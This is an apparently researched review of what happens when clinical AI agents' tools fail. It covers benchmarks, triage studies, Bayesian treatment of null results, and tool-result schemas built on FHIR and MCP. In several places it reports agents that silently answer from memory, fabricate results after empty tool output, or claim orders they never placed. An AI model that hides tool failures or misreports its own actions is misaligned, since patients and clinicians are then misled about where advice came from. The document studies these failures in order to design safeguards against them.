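When a tool fails and the agent answers from memory without telling anyone, the answer is only as accurate as the model alone, but the patient believes it came from the tool. Tests of models without tools therefore give an estimate of how much accuracy is lost in a silent fallback.

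Clinical calculations are the best-studied case. Ahn reports that Goodell and colleagues compared agents with and without purpose-built calculators. That comparison was published in 2025, so the models it tested are now old. Most later work uses MedCalc-Bench, a set of patient notes with questions that can each be answered with one of 55 standard calculators. Zhong and colleagues used a corrected version to compare a small fine-tuned model answering alone with the same model passing the patient's values to a calculator. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, tried the simpler method of pasting the formula into the prompt.

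| Study | Model | Wrong without help (%) | Wrong with help (%) | Kind of help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodell and colleagues, reported by Ahn | LLaMA-based agents | 88 | 16 | Calculators |
| Goodell and colleagues, reported by Ahn | GPT-based agents | 64 | 4.8 | Calculators |
| Zhong and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 30.5 | 13.3 | Calculators |
| Krohn-Grimberghe | GLM-4.7 | 64.0 | 14.5 | Formula in the prompt |
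| Krohn-Grimberghe | GLM-4.6V | 48.1 | 18.5 | Formula in the prompt |

The questions and scoring differ between rows, so only the gap within each row matters here. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) reports unaided performance across a broader set of models. Its 61 models, many of them small, averaged 44% correct on MedCalc-Bench without a calculator.

A reviewer who looks only at overall accuracy can easily miss this cost. If a calculator fails in a fraction *f* of calls and the agent silently does the sum itself each time, the overall error rate is

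(1 − *f*) × (error rate with the tool) + *f* × (error rate without it).

Given the figures for the GPT-based agents, a calculator that fails in 2% of calls would raise the overall error rate from 4.8% to 6.0%. That increase could be mistaken for noise on a dashboard, even though nearly two in three answers are wrong for the patients whose calls failed.

The formula assumes that the agent does as well after a failure as it would have done with no tool at all, which may be too optimistic. Yang and colleagues found with planted errors that a plausible wrong result often leads a model to get wrong what it would have got right alone. Failures are also probably more common in harder cases, because a tool is more likely to break on a noisy recording or an unusual unit, which the model will often find hard too.

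Most of the unaided errors on MedCalc-Bench came from recalling formulas. Krohn-Grimberghe attributes about 30 percentage points of the benchmark's difficulty to recall and only 3 to 5 points to finding the right values in the patient's note. Several calculators exist in more than one version, such as the 2009 and 2021 equations for kidney function, and a model may recall a version other than the one the question expects. The harm from losing a calculator therefore depends on what the agent uses instead. An agent with the current formula in its prompt is much more likely to answer correctly than one working from memory, though GLM-4.7 still got one answer in seven wrong with the formula in its prompt.

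Some of the measured error comes from the benchmark itself. Krohn-Grimberghe found more than 20 mistakes in its official calculators. One was a misspelled field name, "liver_diease", which removed the points for liver disease from every affected patient's score on a standard index of chronic illness. The code still ran and returned a score. Zhong and colleagues' calculators also never crashed during the main test, but 66 of the 1,100 final answers were wrong even though the calculator had received the right inputs. Some of those 66 were mismatches in rounding or format, and others were real errors like the steroid dose.

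The newest models may lose much less accuracy when a calculator tool fails. In *MedPhysBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical physics calculations, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 all answered at least 99% of the questions correctly. If they can do that without a calculator, silently falling back on their own arithmetic will rarely produce a wrong number in a routine calculation. The few remaining errors would be hard for a reader to spot. For example, one question named a radiation-dosimetry protocol that uses a reference temperature of 22 °C, but Claude Opus 5.5 used 20 °C, which comes from a different protocol.

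Better models don't help in the same way when the failed tool is a record search, because the missing information is about one particular person. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) gives some idea of how much that information matters, using 15,555 real health conversations from ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A second language model rated the safety of the advice, first without and then with a profile of what the same user had disclosed in earlier conversations. Without the profile, 21 to 26% of conversations in each country were rated high-risk. Adding it raised that share by 13 to 17 percentage points, and about one in four conversations first rated safe were then rated unsafe for the person asking. For example, fasting is low-risk for a healthy adult but not for someone with an ulcer.

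An agent that carries on after losing access to the chart will tend to give this kind of generic advice. The ratings are a language model's judgements of risk, not a count of injuries, and they give no evidence that a tool failed in these conversations. They still suggest that generally sound advice can be wrong for the patient whose record didn't load.

### Triage with and without test results

The sore-throat case comes from a larger test of how urgently ChatGPT Health told people to seek care. Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with symptoms alone and one that added findings such as blood test results and vital signs. Ramaswamy and colleagues varied details such as the patient's sex and race and whether a friend had played down the symptoms, and collected 960 responses. Three doctors set the right level of urgency for each case.

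In the result that drew most attention, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies (33 of 64 responses), meaning it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. All 64 responses came from two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 under-triaged responses. In a separate set of 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, the service recognised the emergency every time. The 52% figure is therefore good evidence of a problem with conditions that become dangerous as they progress, but it is not a reliable estimate for emergencies in general.

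In the paired versions, leaving out the findings lowered overall accuracy from 77.9% to 54.6% and raised the share of non-urgent cases advised to seek more care than they needed from 34% to 95%. In emergencies, under-triage was 47% without the findings and 56% with them, a gap that could easily be chance. On this evidence, losing a test result mainly leads to needless referrals, and a reassuring result can be more dangerous than a missing one.

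Some of the individual answers suggest the same thing. In the ketoacidosis case, some ChatGPT Health responses recommended care within 24 to 48 hours and described the patient's potassium and creatinine as reassuring, although the other blood results already showed an emergency. In another scenario, a 27-year-old reported thoughts of taking a lot of pills. A banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt contained no test results, and in none of the 16 when it included normal blood tests, which have no bearing on suicide risk. The banner appeared inconsistently across the other suicide scenarios, so the blood tests may not be the whole explanation. But if a real normal result can have this effect, an invented one could too, and it would then affect the agent's later advice as well as the patient's peace of mind.

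Neither Goodell and colleagues nor Ramaswamy and colleagues tested tool failure. Goodell's team compared agents with and without a calculator, and Ramaswamy's team compared prompts with and without the findings. The models received no sign that an expected result was missing. The two studies therefore estimate how good the advice is without the calculator or the findings, but not how often an agent would hide that a result was missing.

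Newer systems have done better on other cases. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk respiratory cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash 8 and Grok 4.1 11. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* describes an assistant that under-triaged 28 of 406 urgent cases (6.9%), above the 5% limit its evaluators had set in advance. Neither study repeated the ChatGPT Health scenarios, so we can't tell from them whether that service has improved. But they do suggest that 52% is far too high to assume for a current model that loses a test result.

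### Alerts that stopped and nobody noticed

Hospitals had silent software failures long before they had language models, and Wright and colleagues traced several in detail. One involved an alert at Brigham and Women's Hospital for patients taking amiodarone, which treats irregular heart rhythms but often disturbs the thyroid. The alert prompted the doctor when a patient's yearly thyroid test was overdue.

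In November 2009, amiodarone's internal code in the hospital's record system changed from 40 to 7099. Nobody updated the alert, which still checked for code 40. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so their doctors still saw the alert. New patients had the new code, but the alert wasn't due until they had taken the drug for a year, so the fault had no visible effect for the first year. After that, the number of alerts fell slowly as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and patients with the new code replaced them.

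The fault lasted more than three years, until February 2013. One of the researchers found it by accident while demonstrating the alert to outsiders, when the alert didn't appear for test patients who should have triggered it. The repair took a day. Wright and colleagues estimate that 9,774 of about 33,000 expected alerts never appeared. The number of patients affected is lower, because one patient can trigger the same alert many times. The researchers didn't trace how many patients missed a test or came to harm.

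The team then plotted the daily counts for all 201 active alerts and found that a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had failed for 850 days. People notice unwarranted alerts much more readily than missing ones. When software faults produced too many alerts, as with the antiplatelet drugs, doctors complained almost at once.

These faults occurred at more than one hospital. Of 29 chief medical information officers who answered the team's survey, 27 had seen at least one such malfunction, and 24 had learned of malfunctions from users' reports. None was totally confident of catching every fault before it reached users. The survey was small and its respondents chose to take part, but *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) later described nine more cases from various healthcare organisations, again including alerts that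 failed to appear.

These cases show that trained staff can work beside a broken safety tool for years, although all of the software followed fixed rules, so they can't show how a language model would behave. An agent's silent fallback may be even harder to notice, because an attentive doctor might wonder about a missing alert, whereas an agent that answers from memory produces something that reads like the expected result.

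### Whether the user would catch the error

A patient using a consumer assistant may be the only person who checks the answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well people do this. They gave each of 1,298 UK adults one or two of ten medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and how urgently to seek care. Some participants used a chatbot running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches.

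When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, worse than the control group, and were no better than that group at choosing the right level of care.

The chatbot suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants then listed an average of 1.33 conditions themselves, of which 38.7% were correct. If they had been good at telling correct suggestions from wrong ones, the second percentage would have been much higher than the first. They dropped many of the suggestions, but dropped correct ones nearly as often as wrong ones.

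In separate conversations, two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The chatbot correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. Neither could know that the other had received the opposite advice. Two participants' explanations of their choices suggested that they had treated the chatbot as they would a person, and one of them said it "seemed pretty confident".

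Some of Bean and colleagues' participants did steer the chatbot away from a mistake, and one seems to have held back information on purpose to test its suggestions. The models they used are also old, and clearer answers from current ones might be easier to judge. But the participants could compare each suggestion with the symptoms in front of them. A patient who reads that the ECG showed no abnormality can't make that comparison and has no visible reason to doubt such a plausible sentence, because the classifier's null appears only in the tool result.

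It's hard to tell how often a silent or wrong fallback has injured a patient. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found no study that reported a serious adverse event attributable to AI triage. That is somewhat encouraging about triage tools as a group, but it offers little reassurance about silent fallbacks, because patients who don't know that a tool failed can't report the failure as the cause of any harm.

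## What a missing test result means, and how a tool should report it

A null result can be evidence about the patient even though it contains no finding. If a heart rhythm disorder makes recordings harder to classify, people who get no reading are more likely than average to have the disorder. If they got no reading because a server was down, they are no more likely to have it than anyone else. An agent that receives only `"rhythm": null` can't tell which happened, and it has no grounds in either case to tell the patient that the rhythm is normal.

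### The chance of illness after a null

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how far a null can be from a negative. The numbers here are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. Suppose 10% of the people who use a diagnostic tool are ill. The tool returns null for 30% of the ill people and 10% of the well ones. When it does return a finding, the finding is right 90% of the time in both groups. Out of 1,000 people, 100 are ill and 900 are well, and their results divide like this:

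| Result | Ill | Well | Total | Chance of illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 63 | 81 | 144 | 43.8% |
| Null | 30 | 90 | 120 | 25.0% |
| Negative | 7 | 729 | 736 | 1.0% |

The same figure for the null comes from the formula:

P(ill | null) = P(null | ill) × P(ill) / [P(null | ill) × P(ill) + P(null | well) × P(well)]

= (0.30 × 0.10) / (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.90) = 0.03 / 0.12 = 25%

Before the test, each person had a 10% chance of being ill. A null result raises that to 25%, and a negative result lowers it to about 1%. An agent that reports a null as a negative therefore reassures people who have a 25% chance of being ill as if their chance were about 1%.

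Treating nulls as negatives also lowers the tool's sensitivity in practice. Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom a test identifies. The tool identified 63 of the 70 ill people who got a finding, or 90%. If the agent also counts the 30 ill people with a null as negative, the number of missed cases rises from 7 to 37, and sensitivity falls to 63%.

Other common measures barely change. Specificity, the share of well people whom a test correctly clears, rises from 90% to 91% because the 90 well people with a null now count as correct negatives. Overall accuracy falls from 90% to 88%. A reviewer who looks only at accuracy could easily overlook that the tool now misses more than a third of the ill people.

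### Why the reason for the null matters

The 25% figure depends on nulls being three times as common among ill people as among well people. Suppose instead that the tool's server goes down for an hour and everyone who uses it in that hour gets a null. The outage affects ill and well people equally, so the two rates cancel in the formula and the chance of illness stays at 10%.

In practice, a tool will return both kinds of null. Suppose an outage destroys 20% of all readings at random, and the remaining 80% behave as before. Of 1,000 people, 296 now get a null, of whom 44 (about 15%) are ill. People caught by the outage have a 10% chance of illness and people with unreadable results have a 25% chance, so the 15% figure is too high for the first group and too low for the second. If the tool returns the same null for both groups, nobody can tell them apart.

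A missing result can be reassuring. Many laboratories run a second thyroid test only when the first is abnormal, so a patient may have no second result because the first was normal. An agent can explain this if it has the reason, but otherwise it can report only that the second result is missing.

To work out how likely a patient is to have a condition after a real tool returns null, a builder needs to know how often the tool returns null for people with and without that condition. Accuracy studies often leave out null results, but a few report them.

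### Inconclusive readings from smartwatches

Campo, Elie and colleagues (2022), in *Atrial Fibrillation Detection With an Analog Smartwatch*, tested the Withings ScanWatch on 262 cardiology patients at four sites in Paris. Each patient had a 30-second ECG from the watch and a standard 12-lead ECG from a hospital machine at the same time. Three cardiologists who had not seen the watch's classification read the hospital recordings. The watch's software sorted each of its own recordings into four categories, one of which was "Noise". These are its results for the patients who had either atrial fibrillation or a normal rhythm:

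| Watch result | Atrial fibrillation | Normal rhythm |
|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | 77 | 0 |
| Normal rhythm | 3 | 109 |
| Other | 7 | 3 |
| Noise | 13 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 113 |

The watch returned "Noise" for 13% of the patients with atrial fibrillation and 0.9% of those with a normal rhythm. It wrongly classified the rhythm as normal in 3 of the 100 patients with atrial fibrillation. An agent that reported "Noise" as "no abnormality was found" would have increased the number of these patients who were falsely reassured from 3 to 16.

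The watch's headline sensitivity of 96.3% excludes "Noise" and "Other" results. With every result counted, sensitivity is 77%. Both figures are correct, but a patient about to take a reading needs the lower one, because the reading may turn out to be unusable.

We can't tell from these patients exactly how much a "Noise" result should raise suspicion in someone at home. The rate for normal rhythms is based on a single patient. The patients with atrial fibrillation were also older (74 on average, compared with 62), and more of them were in hospital. Inconclusive results were more common in people over 65, so age or frailty may account for part of the difference. At least one author is also affiliated with Withings. Still, "Noise" results were more common in the patients with atrial fibrillation, which is a good reason not to treat an unreadable trace as mildly reassuring.

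Many null results come from the limits of the software, not from the recording. *Reducing the burden of inconclusive smart device single-lead ECG tracings* compared the manufacturers' algorithms with a newer one on 824 recordings from 206 patients, who each used devices from AliveCor, Apple, Fitbit and Samsung. The manufacturers' algorithms labelled 16% of the recordings inconclusive, with little difference between brands, while the newer algorithm labelled only 1.2% that way. Most of the recordings that the manufacturers' algorithms found inconclusive therefore contained enough signal for some software to attempt an answer. The lower rate alone doesn't make the newer algorithm better, because a conclusive answer can still be wrong.

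Clinical staff can often interpret ECG recordings that software can't. In the meta-analysis *Accuracy and interpretability of smartwatch electrocardiogram for early detection of atrial fibrillation*, sensitivity was 86% for software and 96% for trained staff, who found only 3% of recordings difficult to read. *Atrial Fibrillation and Atrial Flutter Detection Using Deep Learning* summarises an earlier study of the Kardia Band, an ECG strap for the Apple Watch, in which the device could not classify 57 of 169 recordings. Heart-rhythm specialists read the unclassified recordings with 100% sensitivity and 80% specificity for atrial fibrillation. A tool that returns an inconclusive result should therefore keep the recording and report where it is stored, because a clinician may be able to interpret it.

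### Retinal photographs that software can't grade

Software that screens for diabetic eye disease can grade a photograph of the retina only if the photograph is good enough. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared one such system with human graders on 25,326 gradable images from Thailand's national screening programme. Its accuracy figures therefore don't cover patients whose photographs were too poor to grade.

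In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used a deep learning system to detect diabetic eye disease. They found that social and environmental factors affected both the system's performance and the nurses' work. A builder should therefore expect the null rate in a clinic to differ from the one in a published validation, and should measure it there.

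### Counting inconclusive results fairly

Researchers usually summarise a diagnostic test in a 2×2 table, with positive and negative results in the rows and ill and well people in the columns. This table has no row for inconclusive results, so researchers have to drop those results or count them as positive or negative. A 3×2 table adds a row for them. The tables above for the invented tool and the smartwatch follow this pattern, although the smartwatch table splits the inconclusive row in two.

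*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends the 3×2 table together with a cautious scoring rule called "intention to diagnose". Under this rule, an inconclusive result in an ill person counts as a false negative, and one in a well person counts as a false positive. The tool loses credit for every patient it was supposed to diagnose and didn't. The choice of rule makes a large difference:

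| How inconclusive results count | Invented tool: sensitivity / specificity | ScanWatch: sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 90% / 90% | 96.3% / 100% |
| As negatives | 63% / 91% | 77% / 100% |
| Intention to diagnose | 63% / 81% | 77% / 96.5% |

Counting nulls as negatives lowers sensitivity but inflates specificity. An intention-to-diagnose analysis lowers both, which better reflects the situation of a clinic that has to act on every inconclusive result, including those of healthy people.

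*Large Language Models Meet Gynecologic Ultrasound* applied the rule to ChatGPT, which it tested on 300 masses near the ovaries, 155 of them malignant. An inconclusive answer counted as a miss if the mass was malignant and as a false alarm if it was benign. A reviewer could score a clinical agent the same way, so that declining hard cases would not raise its measured accuracy.

There are also different kinds of inconclusive results. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Tests Assessing Ligamentous Injury*, a review of physical tests for ankle injuries, uses three terms from earlier work by Simel and colleagues. A result is uninterpretable if the patient can't undergo the test properly, intermediate if it raises the chance of disease without settling the question, and indeterminate if it doesn't change that chance. In the ankle studies, results were uninterpretable because the joint was too painful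 or swollen to test. The reviewers counted those patients as injured because a clinician would become more suspicious of an ankle that hurts too much to examine. Similarly, if a watch has trouble reading irregular heartbeats, an inconclusive reading is a reason to suspect one.

The methods review *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* separates valid inconclusive results, which belong in the main 3×2 table, from invalid results and missing values, which go in a separate table. That table is also split by whether the patients had the disease, so readers can check whether the losses were random. For an agent's tools, a trace that the classifier processed but could not label would normally go in the main table and a server timeout in the separate one, but nobody can sort them afterwards if the log contains only `null`.

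Intention to diagnose is a rule for scoring a tool, and an agent shouldn't apply it when talking to a patient. A person with an unreadable ECG has no result, rather than a false negative or a false positive, and their chance of illness may be somewhat higher than before the test.

### When the patient doesn't know

Information can also be missing because the patient doesn't know it. In *TrustMed-RL*, Zhan, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on simulated consultations based on published reports of rare diseases. The model interviews a simulated patient, orders examinations and tests, and then gives a diagnosis or defers to a human. Under its interview instructions, the model must treat "I don't know" as unknown, not negative. The simulated patient may deny a symptom only if the case record explicitly lists it as absent.

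In one of their cases, a 27-year-old man has had a hard, growing lump in his right testicle for three months. The model asks whether he ever had an undescended testicle, which raises the risk of testicular cancer, and he says he doesn't know. An agent that recorded "no history of undescended testicle" would lower its estimate of that risk without any evidence. The simulation instead adds the question to a list of topics the patient could not answer, kept separate from the known facts. When the model later asks for his vital signs, it receives "Not available in record", which it can't mistake for normal vital signs.

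TrustMed-RL also records the reason when the model stops without a diagnosis. The reason can be a mismatch, meaning that a returned image shows the wrong body part or the wrong kind of scan, or evidence that is trustworthy but insufficient. Reinforcement learning, in which the model practises consultations and receives a score for each, raised diagnostic accuracy from 24.7% to 37.1%, but the share of wrong-body-part images that the model caught fell from 73.3% to 52.6%. The researchers did not test the "unknown, not negative" rule separately, so its effect on accuracy is unclear.

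### When the stated reason is false

The reason a tool gives for a missing result helps only if it is true. *MedAction* (Hsu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turned 2,896 published case reports into practice cases for diagnostic models. The model receives the patient's complaint and physical examination, then orders tests over up to eight turns. A second language model looks up each test in the case report and returns either the documented finding or a message that the test is UNAVAILABLE.

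The message gives "equipment maintenance or lack of specialized personnel" as the reason the test is unavailable, but the actual reason is that the case report doesn't mention the test. Under its instructions, the model must not order the test again and must treat the gap as a reason to consider other diagnoses.

That advice makes sense inside the simulation. Doctors who write up a case usually describe the tests that led them to the diagnosis, so if the report doesn't include a test for some disease, the patient probably had a different one. In a real hospital, a broken scanner doesn't change the chance of disease, so a model that has learned to look for another diagnosis whenever a machine is reported out of service could abandon a correct one. Hsu and colleagues did not test for this, but it follows from the difference between the stated reason for the missing result and the true one.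 In a later version of the system, the instructions give the real reason, that the test "is not part of this case's workup".

MedAction also gives some evidence that models need practice with missing results. Hsu and colleagues first trained a model on idealised cases in which every test returned an informative result. The model learned the format of a diagnostic work-up but did no better than the untrained model with suitable instructions. It also easily got stuck when a case departed from the ideal path. Adding cases in which tests could be unavailable or inconclusive improved its diagnoses. Those cases also contained wrong turns and came from different teacher models, so the missing results alone may not explain the improvement.

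### When the value exists but the search misses it

An empty search result can accurately reflect the query and still mislead. *ART* (Mantravadi, Dalmia and Mukherji, 2026) describes how some agents searching simulated hospital records reported "no recent potassium level found" for patients who had valid potassium results on file. The researchers found these mistakes while preparing a new set of test tasks. They suspect that the agents filtered the dates wrongly or sent incomplete queries, but they don't say how many cases there were.

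In one ART task, the agent must review an elderly patient's latest potassium result and order replacement potassium if it is low. The value on file is 3.0, below the normal range of 3.5 to 5.5. An agent that finds no value has no basis for placing the order, so the patient goes untreated for a condition that can disturb the heart's rhythm.

Telling the models to sort results by date fixed most of the retrieval problem. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both old models now, had found the right value in 42.5% and 54.5% of retrieval tasks. With the new instruction, both reached 100% on 200 tasks. The improvement shows that the data was there and the query was at fault. It doesn't show how often the models had wrongly reported a value missing, because the earlier failures also include outdated values.

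"No potassium result found" can mean that the patient has never had the test, that the search covered the wrong dates, or that the search never reached the right laboratory. Only the first is a fact about the patient's record, and even then the patient's potassium level is unknown. To tell these cases apart, the agent needs to know which dates and laboratories the search covered.

### What a tool result should contain

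These cases suggest a short list of fields for every clinical tool result, whether or not the call succeeded.

| Field | What goes in it | The mistake it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Status | One word from a fixed list: `ok`, `partial`, `inconclusive`, `not_found`, `error` or `unknown` | Taking an empty field for a finding |
| Reason | A code that software can read, and a sentence for the model | Treating an outage like an unreadable trace |
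| Value | The finding with its unit, or null | Taking a placeholder such as 0 or "none" for a measurement |
| Time | When the sample or recording was taken, and when the tool ran | Presenting last year's result as today's |
| Patient identity | The identifier stored with the data | Using another patient's result |
| Retry | Whether repeating the call is safe, and whether it could help | Duplicate orders and pointless repeats |
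| Coverage, for searches | The dates and sources searched, and the number of matches | Reporting that a value doesn't exist when the search missed it |

Two of these fields are easy to get wrong. The patient identifier has to come from the returned data. If the harness copies it from the request, it will always match, even when the record belongs to someone else. The retry field has to show separately whether a retry is safe and whether it could work. Rerunning a classifier on the same noisy recording is safe but useless, while resending a prescription after a timeout might work but could create a duplicate.

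A badly designed tool might return this for the patient with palpitations:

```json
{
  "status": "completed",
  "rhythm": null,
  "abnormalities": []
}
```

The empty list is even worse than a bare null. A programmer may take it to mean that the software stopped before it looked for abnormalities, but to a language model asked whether the ECG is all right, it looks very much like a result saying that none were found.

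A better result for the same recording would be:

```json
{
  "tool": "classify_rhythm",
  "status": "inconclusive",
  "reason": {
    "code": "recording_too_noisy",
    "detail": "The classifier could read only 9 of 30 seconds. This is not a normal result."
  },
  "value": null,
  "patient_id": "P-2093",
  "recording": "watch_0412",
  "recorded_at": "2026-12-04T13:12:00Z",
  "processed_at": "2026-12-04T13:20:41Z",
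  "retry": {
    "safe": true,
    "same_recording_may_help": false,
    "new_recording_may_help": true
  }
}
```

The agent can now tell the patient that the recording was too noisy to read and that another one might work. A clinician can find the original trace. If the classifier's server had been down instead, the status would be `error`, the reason code would be something like `service_unavailable`, and `same_recording_may_help` would be true. The patient would then know that neither their heart nor how they wore the watch had caused the problem.

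If the tool can't determine why it failed, it should give the reason as `unknown`, because a guess could mislead the agent as badly as MedAction's imaginary equipment fault. The result also shouldn't include a probability of illness unless someone has measured how often the tool returns null in similar patients with and without the illness.

A clear result gives the agent the information it needs to answer honestly, but doesn't guarantee that it will. In experiments by Kaynar and colleagues, agents fabricated somewhat less often after an explicit message than after an empty result, but some still did.

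### What FHIR and the Model Context Protocol provide

Builders don't have to invent all of these fields. FHIR, the standard format for health data, has a way to explain a missing value. Test results and measurements in FHIR are records called Observations. If an Observation has no value, it can have a `dataAbsentReason` instead, with a code from a standard list. The most useful codes for an agent are:

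| Code | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `not-performed` | Nobody carried out the test | The laboratory skipped the second thyroid test because the first was normal |
| `error` | A fault in a system or process left the value unavailable | The analyser failed during the potassium test |
| `temp-unknown` | The value may become known later | The blood culture is still growing |
| `asked-unknown` | Someone asked, and the source didn't know | The patient can't say whether he had an undescended testicle |
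| `asked-declined` | Someone asked, and the source declined to answer | The patient would rather not discuss alcohol |
| `masked` | Privacy or security rules hide the value | The agent has no permission to see an HIV result |

The `asked-unknown` code matches the rule in *TrustMed-RL* that "I don't know" does not mean "no". The list handles inconclusive tests less well. A noisy ECG and a crashed classifier could both be coded as `error`, although they mean different things for the patient. A tool can still record the difference, because FHIR allows a text explanation and, where no standard code fits, other codes.

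`dataAbsentReason` explains a gap inside a record that exists. For problems with the request itself, FHIR has a separate type of record called an OperationOutcome. It lists one or more issues, each with a severity, a code such as `timeout`, `not-found`, `forbidden` or `throttled`, and optional details. A server can also include one in an otherwise successful search, next to the entries it did find:

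```json
{
  "resourceType": "OperationOutcome",
  "issue": [{
    "severity": "warning",
    "code": "incomplete",
    "diagnostics": "Results from the outside laboratory did not load."
  }]
}
```

This warning would let the agent recognise a partial result, but only if it reaches the model. If a harness extracts the potassium values and discards everything else, including the warning, the agent will receive a partial list that looks complete.

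Many agents now call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI applications to outside software. An MCP tool result can include an `isError` flag. When the flag is true, the call failed, and the model receives the error message in the result and can respond to it. If the flag is missing, the application treats the call as successful. Some failures, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist, can come back as protocol errors instead of tool results, and the harness has to pass these to the model separately.

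The `isError` flag can only be true or false, so it can't express most of the differences that matter here. If a classifier runs correctly but the recording is too noisy, there has been no software error, and the result may well arrive with `isError` set to false. Code that checks only the flag will treat that result as a success.

The flag also doesn't explain why a call failed. Schlapbach (2026) points out in *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* that MCP has no standard way to distinguish a missing record from a rate limit or an invalid login, although each calls for a different response. Schlapbach works for the Swiss Federal Railways and bases the analysis partly on running more than ten connected agents, none of them described as clinical. Schlapbach proposes that each tool's description list the failures the tool can produce and how to recover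 from each.

A clinical tool can report why a result is missing within the existing standards. It can set `isError` for real faults, put its own status and reason in every result, and copy across any `dataAbsentReason` or OperationOutcome from the hospital's record system. Its description can state that `inconclusive` means the test ran without reaching a finding, and that `not_found` applies only to the dates and sources listed. Much of this information already exists in the software between the hospital and the model, but is easily lost when a programmer reduces a detailed response to a single value or an error message too vague to show the cause.

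## Checking results and record changes before relying on them

Even if a tool result includes the patient's identifier, the status of the test and the number of matches, the agent may use it without checking these against its request. The harness can do this check instead, because it already handles every call and a few lines of code can compare two patient identifiers exactly.

Zhan and colleagues ran the most direct clinical test of this idea. They built MedToolFault, a suite of broken hospital-record tools, and MedGuard, a wrapper that sits between the agent and its tools. MedGuard checks what a search returns and whether an order reached the record.

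### Grading the record as well as the answer

MedToolFault has 300 tasks in a simulated hospital record, and 67 of them require the agent to change the record. The tasks come from an older public test set, MedAgentBench, which originally checked the text of each order without carrying it out, so it couldn't show whether sending an order twice created a duplicate. MedToolFault carries out the orders and then checks the record.

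A run counts as a "safe success" if the answer is correct, the record contains the change the task called for, and the agent made no forbidden change. Suppose the task is to order potassium for a patient whose level is low. An agent that reports placing the order but never did so fails because the record lacks the order, and an agent that placed it twice fails because the duplicate is a forbidden change. Orders with the wrong contents and orders in another patient's chart are also forbidden. Zhan and colleagues count forbidden changes separately as "unsafe states". A missing order is a failure but not an unsafe state, although it could harm a patient more than a duplicate would.

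The test software introduces six classes of fault, and MedGuard has a response to each:

| Fault | Number | What the test software does | What MedGuard does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface drift | 152 | Rejects the field name `patient` and expects `subject` | Looks up the current name and corrects the request |
| Temporary failure | 255 | Returns a 503 error | Repeats the search a limited number of times |
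| Stale evidence | 71 | Returns an outdated measurement | Reads the main record again, including every page |
| Patient mismatch | 104 | Returns another patient's results | Compares patient references and searches the right chart |
| Conflicting sources | 104 | Returns a preliminary result that contradicts the final one | Keeps finalised results from the main record |
| Unconfirmed write | 120 | Times out, having saved the order in half the cases | Compares the record before and after |

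Zhan and colleagues ran these 806 faults on 255 of the tasks with eight small open models, one of them both with and without written reasoning. The failure rates of 32.2 to 67.8% for unguarded agents leave out tasks that the same model couldn't do with working tools. This matters because some models solved few tasks even without faults (13.3% for Llama 3.1 8B).

These rates include faults that were never triggered because the agent did not make the relevant call, so the failure rate among agents that encountered a fault could be higher.

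### Checking a search result

When an agent searches for a patient's potassium results, for example, MedGuard compares the patient reference in each result with the patient in the request. If they differ, it searches the requested patient's chart again and never relabels another patient's data.

Language models are bad at noticing such mismatches. *Clinical Agents Don’t Care* tested six models on copying diagnosis codes from the headers of emergency visits into patients' records. In each altered batch of ten visits, one had another patient's header, a record number with one wrong digit, or a wrong age. The models could write "UNKNOWN" if they were unsure. GPT-4.1 did so in 17.4% of runs with a swapped header and never caught the subtler changes. GPT-5-chat never flagged a mismatch. Newer models may be more careful, but code that compares the two record numbers would catch the wrong digit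 every time. A systematic review, *Large Language Models in Clinical Neurology*, recommends such fixed checks on patient identifiers.

MedGuard also rereads the main record, in case the first answer came from an outdated copy, and keeps only results with the status "final", "amended" or "corrected". HL7, which maintains the FHIR standard, defines these statuses and the ones MedGuard excludes in *Observation Status*. A "preliminary" result may be incomplete or unverified. A "cancelled" result has no value because the laboratory never started or never finished the measurement, and a result marked "entered-in-error" should never have existed.

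A filter that drops preliminary results is too strict for some clinical uses. A preliminary blood culture that grows bacteria can be a reason to start antibiotics before the final report, but the filter leaves the agent with no culture result. When no final result exists yet, it would be safer to pass on the preliminary one, labeled as preliminary.

The wrapper then has to make sure it has every page of results. Canvas Medical, an electronic health record vendor, documents a server that returns ten results unless the request asks for more. In its example, 19 observations match the search, and the other nine arrive only when the software follows a link to the next page. MedGuard follows these links itself, so the agent doesn't have to.

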